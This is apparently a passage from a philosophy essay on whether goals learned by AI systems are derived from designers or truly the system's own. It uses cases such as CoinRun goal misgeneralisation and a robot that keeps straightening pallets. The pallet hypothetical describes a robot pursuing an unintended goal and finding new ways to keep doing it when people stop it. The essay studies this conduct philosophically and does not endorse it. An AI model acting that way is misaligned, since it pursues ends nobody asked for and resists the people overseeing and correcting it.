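The engineer deliberately trained the robot to seek current. Searle would call this goal derived, and Dennett would agree but say the same of human goals. The closest human parallel is Ernie rather than Sally, because the psychologists had to erase Sally's kindness, while an untrained network has no values to erase. Retraining a system that already has goals is more like what happened to Sally. Fischer and Ravizza would still deny that the robot is responsible, but only because it can't take responsibility for anything, which is also true of the scrapyard copy.

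Suppose the engineer dies and the warehouse closes, but the robot keeps finding working plates and learning new routes to them. Its behaviour is still organised around the old outcome, whereas the vending machine's standard of success changed with its owners. In this respect the robot's goal is like the boy's wish for breakfast. But on Butlin's account the standard still depends on what the learning process is for, and the engineer decided that. Someone who accepts that account can therefore say that the engineer's purpose is still part of what makes running out of power a failure, even after his death.

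The designer objection is weaker when the goal is unintended. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to run past the coin to the end of the level, so if that is its goal, it can't derive from a matching purpose. A defender of the objection could deny that it is a real goal, or say that it comes from the researchers' general purpose in building the agent. The second answer treats any result of a plan as part of the plan, which would make the farmer's son's breakfast part of his parents' plan too. But like Natalie's wish, a goal that arises by accident can be free of other people's purposes and still not be governed by the system.

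Finally, a goal might form after release. Suppose the robot once pushed pallets aside to reach its plate. Years later, it straightens pallets whenever it is idle, even where they block nothing, and finds new ways to do it when somebody stops it. A robot that learns only from rewards would normally stop doing something that earned none. Straightening pallets looks like the best candidate for an original goal, because neither the engineer nor the owner asked for it and it no longer serves anything they did ask for.

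However, the date on which a goal forms doesn't make the difference by itself. A designer with Diana's knowledge could choose the starting weights so that the robot would begin straightening pallets in its tenth year. Real engineers can't do that, but they can plan for a kind of goal. If a company sells robots that learn what each household likes, one of them may come to aim at having lunch ready at one o'clock. That robot would have formed its goal after release, but the company would have intended it to form goals of that kind.

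### Origin or the power to revise

Origins are hard to use as a test of whether a goal is a system's own, and so is the system's ability to examine the goal and give it up. Sally examines her new desire and keeps it because it fits her values, but the psychologists implanted those values too. Similarly, a robot that reviews its goals by a standard its engineer trained into it will tend to keep the goals he would approve of. A goal can also be original even if the system can't revise it, as with an animal's hunger.

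It may matter more whether *somebody else* keeps the goal in place. Eddy Nahmias raised the related point that people may assume the neuroscientists would have induced more selfishness in Plum if he had been more altruistic. Pereboom answers by stipulating that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units. That repairs his argument, but an AI developer may either train a system once and lose control of it, or monitor the system and retrain it whenever its goals change. In the second case, the system keeps its goal only while the goal suits the developer, so it is closer to the vending machine.

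A developer's readiness to retrain a system isn't enough to make the system's goal derived. The voter in the Frankfurt-style example still made her own choice, because the device in her brain never had to act. If a system would have kept its goal without any retraining, the developer watching it is like that device. The designer objection is stronger when the system would have dropped the goal and the developer keeps restoring it.
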